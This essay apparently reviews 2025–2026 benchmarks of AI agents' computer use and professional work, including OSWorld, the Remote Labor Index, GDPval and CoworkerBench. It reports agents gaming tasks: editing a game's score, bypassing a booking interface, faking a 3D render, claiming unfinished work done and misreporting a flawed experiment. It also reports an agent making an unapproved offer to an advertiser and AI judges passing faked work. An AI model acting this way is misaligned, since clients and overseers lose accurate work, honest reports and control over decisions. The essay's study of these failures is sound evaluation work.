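| OSWorld-V2, August tasks, Anthropic's settings | Partial credit | Fable 5.1 77.9%, Opus 5 75.4%, Fable 5 72.9% |
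| OSWorld-V2, August tasks, official settings, offline set | Partial credit | GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, Opus 5 70.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Partial credit | Fable 5.2 89.3%, Opus 5.5 87.2%, Fable 5.1 83.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5%, GPT-6 Astra 79.5% |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September, uses the tasks that work without an internet connection and notes that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for its own figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% under Anthropic's settings and 70.2% under the official ones. That difference of about five points is twice Astra's lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table. Anthropic's settings were strict in at least one respect, since its models scored zero whenever their safeguards were triggered.

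The version of the test matters as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Astra scored 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1, about seven points more than OpenAI had reported for the same model on the previous version. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), scored highest, at 89.3%. Google's new model, announced less than two weeks earlier in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), scored 81.5%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements.

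Progress within a single version was still quick. Fable 5.2 scored almost six points higher than Fable 5.1 and missed about a third less of the available credit. Agents also became faster. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for an OSWorld-V2 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, Astra 41.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, a couple of points above Fable 5.2. The top agent therefore differs between tests, and agents still have a good deal of trouble with business processes.

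### Two meanings of "solved"

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could "zip through spreadsheets, fill out forms, and navigate across webpages", often faster than any person. He thought it reasonable to call Astra the first model of the "AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that he admitted AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he had originally predicted. Two months earlier, Steelman Labs had written that agents were so unreliable, slow and expensive that it was easier to do the work yourself.

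Better models explain part of this disagreement, but Brockman and Steelman Labs also have different standards. Brockman was talking about useful results on common office tasks, while Steelman Labs wants an agent that can use any interface a person can, which is nearly the same as the second premise of the milestone argument. Steelman Labs is also building a model to meet that standard, so it has a commercial reason to judge existing models inadequate.

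Its main evidence is that agents often get good scores by avoiding the interface. In the hotel task, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the site sends bookings, and sent the reservation there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought the train ticket in much the same way. In a task that required playing a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the recorded score to 150.

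A hotel guest may not care how an agent made the booking. The game is more worrying because its score matters only as a record of having played. Office software contains many records like this. An accounts-payable clerk who marked an invoice as matched without opening the delivery record would still pass a test that checks only the system's end state. A direct request may also bypass checks in a website's forms, which is why Steelman Labs warns of unexpected side effects.

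Steelman Labs argues that agents take these detours because they are bad at the simple parts of a task. On WebGames, a set of small web tasks that require ordinary reaction times and mouse control, people succeed more than 95% of the time and models are far behind. An agent that works from one screenshot to the next misses whatever happens in between, and it uses the same large model to press a button as to plan the job. In OSWorld-V2, agents spend most of their actions reading and operating the screen, which leaves fewer for planning and correcting mistakes. Steelman Labs calls building ever larger models "a dead end" and proposes a separate, faster model for the clicking.

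This last claim has held up poorly. Astra, which came out of OpenAI's largest training run by far, scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place to click in screenshots of professional software. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.9%. But ScreenSpot-Pro uses still pictures, so it doesn't measure whether Astra is any better at keeping up with a moving screen. Our clerk doesn't need an agent that can do that, because invoices stay still, but someone who edits video or monitors a live dashboard would.

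OpenAI also regards computer use as unfinished. Its *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), published a month after Astra's launch, names solving complex business problems in specialized software as the next goal. OpenAI is working with Ironclad, which makes contract management software, to turn real contract work into training tasks. Agents are supposed to learn a company's business rules, carry out multi-step processes and check the results against the original request. This is one way to get around the shortage of training data that Patel described, although OpenAI has to do it one kind of software at a time. It also addresses a different weakness from the one Steelman Labs complains about, since an agent with perfect control of a mouse could still approve the wrong contract.

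### Forecasting scores and forecasting consequences

In September 2026, almost two years after Anthropic first released computer use, Forlini wrote that it was still not a mainstream part of working on a computer for most people. A forecaster who correctly predicted every OSWorld score could easily have been wrong about how many people would use agents. *AI 2027* got this right for 2025 because it forecast agents' scores and their number of users separately.

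Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted benchmark scores better than they predicted AI's wider effects. Their median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks and fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. It was far off only on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where they predicted 62% and the actual score was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the ranges they gave for revenue contained the right answer, though they were aiming for 80%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

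Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. That is probably part of the explanation, but there are exceptions. *AI 2027* was well off on SWE-bench Verified but close on OpenAI's revenue, which it put at $18 billion a year and which reached about $20 billion. Patel has remarked that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who forecast early dates, and more useful at the rate predicted by people who forecast late ones. The slow take-up of computer use fits this, but the revenue figures don't. AI companies earned more than the survey's respondents expected, even though half of those respondents thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

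Those respondents forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as the ones who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if they differ on how much the scores mean. It gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. OSWorld scores rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in one year, but this gave neither of them much reason to adopt the other's dates.

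## How much paid remote work can agents complete?

OSWorld's tasks take people a few minutes each, so each one is too small to hire a freelancer for. Since 2025, researchers have also tested agents on larger pieces of professional work, such as a floor plan, a legal opinion or a price quotation. The best published scores on four of these tests now range from 41% to 76%. On the hardest of them, the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025.

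### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is a set of 240 freelance projects, most of which a client had already paid a person to do. To build it, a team from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote jobs. The freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, sold the team 550 samples of their past work for an average of $41 per sample. The team kept fewer than half of the samples and added about 30 projects by professionals whose work it had found online.

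Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. The agent receives only the brief and the files. The professionals reported a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, about the same as for a sample of 275 ordinary Upwork jobs. The median price was $200, the mean was $633, and the whole set was worth about $144,000.

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Much of the set is video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, audio, architecture and games, with smaller amounts of data analysis, data entry and contract law. The team left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a group or waiting months for results, which would probably be hard for agents. But they also left out most kinds of writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. An agent could therefore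 complete a higher or lower share of these 240 projects than of all freelance work.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent passes if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The percentage of projects it passes is called its automation rate, although this measures how much of the work is automatable, not how much firms have automated. The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish, so evaluators now judge the work as a whole. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison.

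Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time by failing almost everything. The team's other checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every success, and two members regraded the work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

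The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. These were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were mostly the cheaper ones. Across all agents, evaluators judged 46% of the work poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and some houses looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements, logos and an interactive chart.

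Being able to use a mouse and a screen did not help much at this stage. GPT-5 completed four projects in a setup where it typed commands and two in one built for computer use. These numbers are too small to prove anything. The available software may have been part of the problem. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, points out that the computer-use setup ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. The agents had to use free substitutes that many professionals would avoid.

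### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate rose slowly at first, reaching 4.17% by February 2026, and then much faster. The table combines scores from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, with scores from the comparison Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2 in November. The numbers of projects are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Source of the score | Projects completed | Automation rate |
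|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Leaderboard, October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Leaderboard, February 2026 | 10 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Leaderboard, July 2026 | 15 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Leaderboard, July 2026 | 20 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Leaderboard, July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, November 2026 | 43 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, November 2026 | 50 | 20.8% |
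| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, November 2026 | 51 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% |

Some news reports from July, including one by The Decoder, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but that figure came from an incomplete test. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The missing 22 covered the various fields and levels of difficulty fairly evenly, and if Fable 5 had failed all of them, its score would have been 14.6%. Both 16.1% of 218 and 14.6% of 240 correspond to 35 successes. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably completed three of the missing projects.

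Agents also had much better resources in July than in the first round, when computer-use sessions lasted an hour by default and no project could cost more than $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The models ran in the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers, with an added computer-use tool.

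The team also gave each agent a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic is a second agent that opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful, because without a critic a larger budget didn't necessarily lead to better work.

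It gives no figures for how much each change added, but some of the scores offer clues. The team told Brand and Burnham that Claude Opus 4.5 had already been given more software and a much longer time limit, and it completed only nine projects. So more time and better tools were not enough for the models of late 2025. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same scaffold with the same time limit, yet Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly because it costs more per token, so most of the difference probably came from the model. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute, because the model and the scaffold both changed.

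The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is the largest so far, and much of it probably comes from better handling of images and 3D models. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, and says it can make animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. Much of the RLI consists of these kinds of work. Between the same two models, the score for reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, while the score on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. The score on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Agents clearly improved at office work too, but these results don't show that they became more than twice as good at it.

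### A bathroom and a ring

One client in the RLI wanted a redesigned bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment, and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements. The original paper prints what appears to be the full brief. In it, the client asks for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic pictures, a sheet of materials and the underlying 3D model. The client also asks for six furniture layouts and, for the best one, separate plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The scanned plan is in metric units, but the client wants feet and inches. A professional reported spending 22 hours on the project.

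Few of these items are difficult on their own, but they all have to describe the same room. If the sink is 20 inches wide in the floor plan, it has to be 20 inches wide in the 3D model and look that wide in the pictures. The client will presumably give the files to a builder, who will order tiles and run pipes based on them.

GPT-5.5 faked the most visible part of one job, an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was a misshapen object with no surface materials. In an OSWorld-V2 task, Claude similarly tried to edit a game's recorded score instead of playing, but the faked bathroom picture could have affected real plumbing work.

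Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. Fable 5's were the best, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted them as finished work. The same was true in a project to redesign an engagement ring with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier agents' rings, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. The newer models' mistakes are harder to notice, which makes their work more useful as a draft and more difficult to grade.

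### Why an automated judge gave inflated scores

Paying people to grade 240 projects for every new model is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, an agent that opened the files in real programs, compared the AI's work with the professional's, and decided whether a client would accept it. The team adjusted the judge's pass mark until its combined success rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%. They then applied the same pass mark to two newer models that had not been used to set it.

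| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The Center for AI Safety argues that the judge fails because grading itself requires computer use. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, turn the model around and see that it doesn't match the picture. Agents are still weak at this, so a judge built from an agent has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

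The way the team set the pass mark probably made things worse. Much of the earlier models' work had obvious faults, such as an empty file or a video that stopped after a few seconds, so a judge could reject it without understanding the project. But GPT-5.5's bathroom project had a good picture in the right folder, and a pass mark that worked for obvious failures would let through a lot of work that only looked finished.

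The judge still ranked the models in a similar order to human evaluators, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), so a developer could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last. But it scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than one percentage point apart, while human evaluators passed a third more of Opus 4.8's projects than of GPT-5.5's.

The same problem affects the critic that helps agents revise their work, because it can't send work back for a fault it doesn't detect. In the bathroom project, the critic either accepted the fake or ran out of budget before GPT-5.5 had corrected it.

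Anthropic doesn't name the graders behind the November scores on its comparison page, but inflated grading probably doesn't explain the 41.3%. If the scores were two to three times too high, Fable 5.1 would have completed only 6% to 9% of the projects, far fewer than the 15.8% that human evaluators credited to its predecessor, Fable 5.

Human grading will also get harder. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to need more time and disagree more often as agents' work got closer to a professional's. An evaluator can easily notice within eleven minutes that a video is too short, but may need longer to find one wrong dimension in a set of architectural drawings.

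### Three other tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts from those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and has to prepare a quotation for a customer, using a price list and international standards that it must look up. Other experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

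Claude Opus 4.1 led the first GDPval results with a score of 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined 74%. Experts therefore preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. Models have improved so much since then that GDPval may no longer distinguish well between the best of them.

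APEX-Agents, from the expert-recruitment company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each taking about two hours. The agent works in deliberately messy folders containing duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. In one task it has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also contain privacy laws from elsewhere. About 90% of the tasks end in a written answer, which an AI judge checks against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable, since checking a fact in a text is much easier than judging the prongs on a ring.

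The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% in September, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor revised the test in between, so some of this increase may not reflect better models. On Mercor's separate accounting test, in which agents use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, the best score was 61.8%.

Agents' Last Exam, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of fields than APEX-Agents. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, including calculating legal fees from a billing register, laying out a circuit board and finding out why a payment system failed. A program compares each result with a hidden correct answer, so the score doesn't depend on opinion, but the test can only include work that has a correct answer.

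In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the top score on Agents' Last Exam at 24.0%, Fable 5 scored 22.0%, and most agents completed none of the tasks in the hardest group (The Executive Brief, *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*). On version 1.1 of the exam, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks, and Kimi 3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed 43.4%.

| Test | Work | Mean human time | Grading | Early top score | Latest top score |
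|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People compare with a professional's work | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare blind with a professional's work | 47%, autumn 2025 | 74%, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | AI judge with a list of facts | 30%, February 2026 | 75.5%, September 2026, revised test |
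| Agents' Last Exam | 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry | Not given | Program with hidden answers | 24.0%, June 2026 | 45.9%, late 2026, revised test |

### Why the scores differ

The same model can score very differently on these tests. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects, although it ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval. Windfall Trust compared the first results of the two tests and suggested that GDPval describes its tasks in detail, while real freelance briefs leave out a lot.

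This is probably not the main reason. The RLI's designers removed projects with incomplete instructions and asked freelancers for anything that was missing. Brand and Burnham conclude that both tests supply the information the agent needs and nothing else. APEX-Agents makes agents search through irrelevant files, yet in February they scored far higher on it than on the RLI.

The type of file agents have to produce explains more of the difference between GDPval and RLI results. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually result in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. RLI projects mostly result in visual or audio work, and a language model is much better at checking a paragraph than at checking whether a cartoon character's arm moves naturally. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, particularly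 in architecture, games and web development.

RLI projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length seems to matter less than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to complete the longer RLI projects. Agents took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

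How strictly a test defines success matters more. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam when only fully completed tasks counted, and 77.4% with partial credit. GDPval is more forgiving because an expert comparing the agent's report with a professional's imperfect one can prefer the agent's even if it contains an error. The program that grades Agents' Last Exam doesn't compare the agent's errors with a professional's. The RLI is closer to GDPval because its evaluators learn to excuse small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones.

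Agents can score low on either test and still do a lot of ordinary work well, because both tests favor harder tasks. Mercor used AI models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of bankers' and lawyers' daily work. The RLI leaves out most writing because it was too easy.

Missing context has a clearer effect when an agent has to piece together information from several places. Snorkel AI also publishes tests of business processes that require this. The best listed model passed 30.5% of the tasks on an insurance underwriting test with incomplete and scattered evidence, and the best on a test of managing sales and revenue records passed 18.4%. Neither list includes Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher, but the listed models are recent.

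The RLI is the least relevant of the four main tests to the accounts-payable clerk, because she works with text and numbers and doesn't need to animate anything. Mercor's accounting test is a closer match, and the best agent still fell well short of a full score. Snorkel AI's tests also resemble her work because the evidence is scattered, as it is when she has to find out why a delivery was ten cartons short.

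### What a high score would show

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI would not show that AI could take over whole professions. In all three, an agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. People doing the same job ask what the client wants, show a draft and revise it after a meeting. They also have to consider the company's policies, its plans and their other work, which the benchmark tasks leave out.

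They instead expected high scores to change how people work. An architect with a good agent might spend less time drawing and more time deciding what to draw, explaining it to the agent and checking the result. Programmers who used coding agents had already seen a similar change. The agent would assist with separate tasks, and the employer would still need the architect.

The Center for AI Safety puts more weight on the trend, arguing that because the RLI covers so many kinds of valuable remote work, the rising automation rate "directly captures" how quickly remote work automation is advancing. Mazeika and colleagues had made a related argument that people who lost jobs doing sums to the calculator could learn other jobs it couldn't do, but an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn the new jobs as well.

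"Directly" is too strong, because the RLI leaves out client contact and teamwork, the parts of remote work that Brand and Burnham are worried about. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at the work they excluded. An automation rate of 41.3% is also far short of all remote work, so the argument about calculators doesn't yet apply.

Top scores rose on all four tests, and even allowing for the revised tests, general improvement is the most plausible explanation. People often dismiss rising scores because a developer can raise its result on one benchmark by training for it. This is harder to do across four tests with different fields, file formats and grading methods, particularly when most of the RLI's projects are private. The improvement was also fast, with the best rate on the RLI going from 4% to 41.3% in the nine months after February.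 Brand and Burnham thought that month that AI would take longer to master the RLI than GDPval or APEX-Agents, which still looks right.

So the scores are good evidence that agents can do a growing share of well-defined assignments, but weak evidence about whether they can hold a job. In a later and more direct test of the second question, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave those two models and four others real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it would expect of an employee.

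## What does a job require beyond operating a computer?

Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. His definition leaves out dealing with other people. It also leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

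An office worker also has to find information that nobody supplied, know when to ask questions, set priorities, notice work that nobody assigned, coordinate with colleagues, check the results, and get better at all of this over months. Until recently, few tests measured these abilities. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) cites a count of 522 prominent benchmarks, fewer than a quarter of which claimed to cover any difficulty caused by the people around a task. Several new tests address this gap by giving an agent a job in a simulated company.

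### Finding information and asking for it

A job can require finding information that is missing from the instructions and the files at hand. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to book the usual room for the board meeting. The assistant can find the room in last quarter's calendar, but the calendar won't show that two new directors have joined and the board needs a bigger room. She has to suspect that something has changed, work out who would know, ask them, and follow up if they don't answer.

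Agents have become good at working out which colleague to ask, but less good at getting all the information they need. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 software assignments, each with only a brief handoff note. The agent had to gather the full requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knew only part of what the agent needed, and then write code that passed hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 took its first question about a requirement to the responsible colleague 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to ask again after a colleague put off answering.

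The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that their changes were meant to satisfy, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When Xuan supplied the complete requirements at the start, the test pass rates of GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments. Missing context therefore explains some of the mistakes, but an agent can still miss a requirement it was given.

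### Priorities and unassigned work

A payroll administrator might have a pay run due at three, a director who wants staff numbers for a two o'clock presentation, and a new employee with no bank details on file. The director is the most senior person asking, but the new employee won't get paid without bank details. The administrator has to decide what to do first, and the next e-mail could change that decision.

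Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes how three agent systems from early 2026 handled office tasks that depended on one another. As the number of tasks in progress rose from 12 to 46, the share that the agents completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. They completed about four tasks under the heavier load, up from about two, but the number left unfinished rose from about 10 to about 42.

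The most important problem may be one that nobody has raised. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this requirement on either date, but it didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027 and could lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past then. Anna hadn't asked about delays, but a good accountant would have warned her.

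*AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a more systematic test of this ability. A program generates an organization, with employment histories, transactions, reports and e-mails, and a hidden record of the tasks that need doing. The agent gets one employee's workspace and must find the tasks from the evidence and from colleagues' requests.

### Knowing what is someone else's decision

An agent that looks for work can also do too much. In CoworkerBench, which Barres and colleagues built at Mercor, an agent spends a day in one of 60 occupations, with coworkers played by other AI models. The tasks are technically easy, such as updating a schedule or sending an e-mail. The agent works through tools instead of a screen, so poor mouse control can't explain its failures.

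In one task the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, updated the listings and told the newsroom. It also offered an advertiser a replacement slot without first getting the sales manager's approval, which the contract in its files required. The agent later told the advertiser that no date was confirmed, but by then the advertiser was treating the slot as available.

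Agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. Within that second group, they passed only 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness, where the most common failure was revealing a secret while refusing to share it. A human resources assistant would make the same mistake if she were asked whether a colleague was leaving and replied that she couldn't discuss it before Friday.

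Longer reasoning didn't help much. It cut failures to take required actions by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. People found discretion hard too. Professionals who took the agent's place scored about the same as the average agent on discretion and 26 percentage points lower on technical checks. The comparison was unfair to the professionals because they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than normal.

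### Checking one's own work

A job requires people to check their work before reporting it done, as a bookkeeper adds up the columns again before telling her manager that the month's accounts balance. Agents often report success too early. In Xuan's evaluation, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had developed. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

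A firm could have a second agent check the first one's work, but the second may miss the same mistakes. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of simulated workdays and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five each objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. All five models also reviewed the records of the two days on which Astra made the unapproved offer, three times each, and approved of its conduct in all 30 reviews. In 19 of those reviews, the model's explanation described the offer and defended it. Fable 5.2, for example, wrote that the slot "is hers to schedule".

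The evidence here was an ordinary e-mail, and the models often read it without detecting anything wrong. By contrast, the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index had trouble inspecting 3D files.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the biggest gap is that models don't learn from doing a job. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he argued that employees are useful more because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements than because of their raw intelligence. A model may start out better than a new hire, but the firm can't train it in the same way. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions improved after he had corrected a few paragraphs, but at the end of the session it lost everything it had learned. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake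 and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025.

One option is to give the model a context long enough to hold everything an employee has seen. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens per minute of thought, a million tokens would cover about 21 working days. But a longer context doesn't help if the agent makes poor use of what it already has. Astra, for example, already had the advertiser's contract in its files. And when Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style and asked it to design a graphic, the model produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much.

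Another reply is that the agent can keep written notes and read them before the next job. Patel doubted that a text summary could hold what people learn from experience, except perhaps in text-heavy work such as programming. The best evidence against his view comes from a board game. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, got much better over ten playthroughs, which no earlier model had done. Outside testers don't normally retrain a company's model between games, so these models presumably kept what they learned as text.

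This is good evidence that models can improve at least somewhat with practice. But ten rounds of a game with fixed rules are much easier to learn from than most jobs. A clerk who starts recording an expense wrongly in March may not find out until an audit in November.

Developers can also retrain a model on a firm's work. Patel objected that his video editors had become very good without a special training program for each part of their job. OpenAI's project with Ironclad, which covers a single kind of software, resembles the kind of training he described. Retraining may get easier. In the human method from Owen and Bye's comparison, a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

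It is less clear that better training in general will make models more discreet. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' scores on a broad index of AI capability with the share of checks each model passed. The correlation was only 0.30 for checks on keeping confidences, against 0.87 for all the others, though the lower figure is uncertain because there were just 36 checks on confidences.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

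Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February experiment by Anson Ho, one of its researchers. Ho chose three tasks that he expected to be difficult for AI, most of them from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one, but all three attempts failed.

| Task | What the agent produced | Ho's chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
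|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website for exploring an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results, with two rounds of comments | A readable draft with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | The main text in one system, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

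The article-writing task shows how hard it can be to convey a preference. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 links to earlier articles as a style guide, then about forty comments on its drafts. Claude added the graphs and links he asked for, but new problems appeared and the writing was still stilted.

By October, Epoch AI had expanded the experiment to 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and each had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

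An agent that scores 65% may be able to do less than 65% of the job, because the items it meets may be the easy ones. For example, the agents could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

One missed item can also undermine the rest of the work. In a pilot experiment, Astra had to test other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce. It set the budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion would have been false even if the report's code were perfect and its charts clear.

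The employer also has to find the mistakes. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and the agent meets 13 of them. The reviewer doesn't know which 13, so she has to check all 20 before she can fix the other seven. To catch Astra's mistake, she would have to check how it set up the experiment as well as the results, which would mean doing a good part of the work herself.

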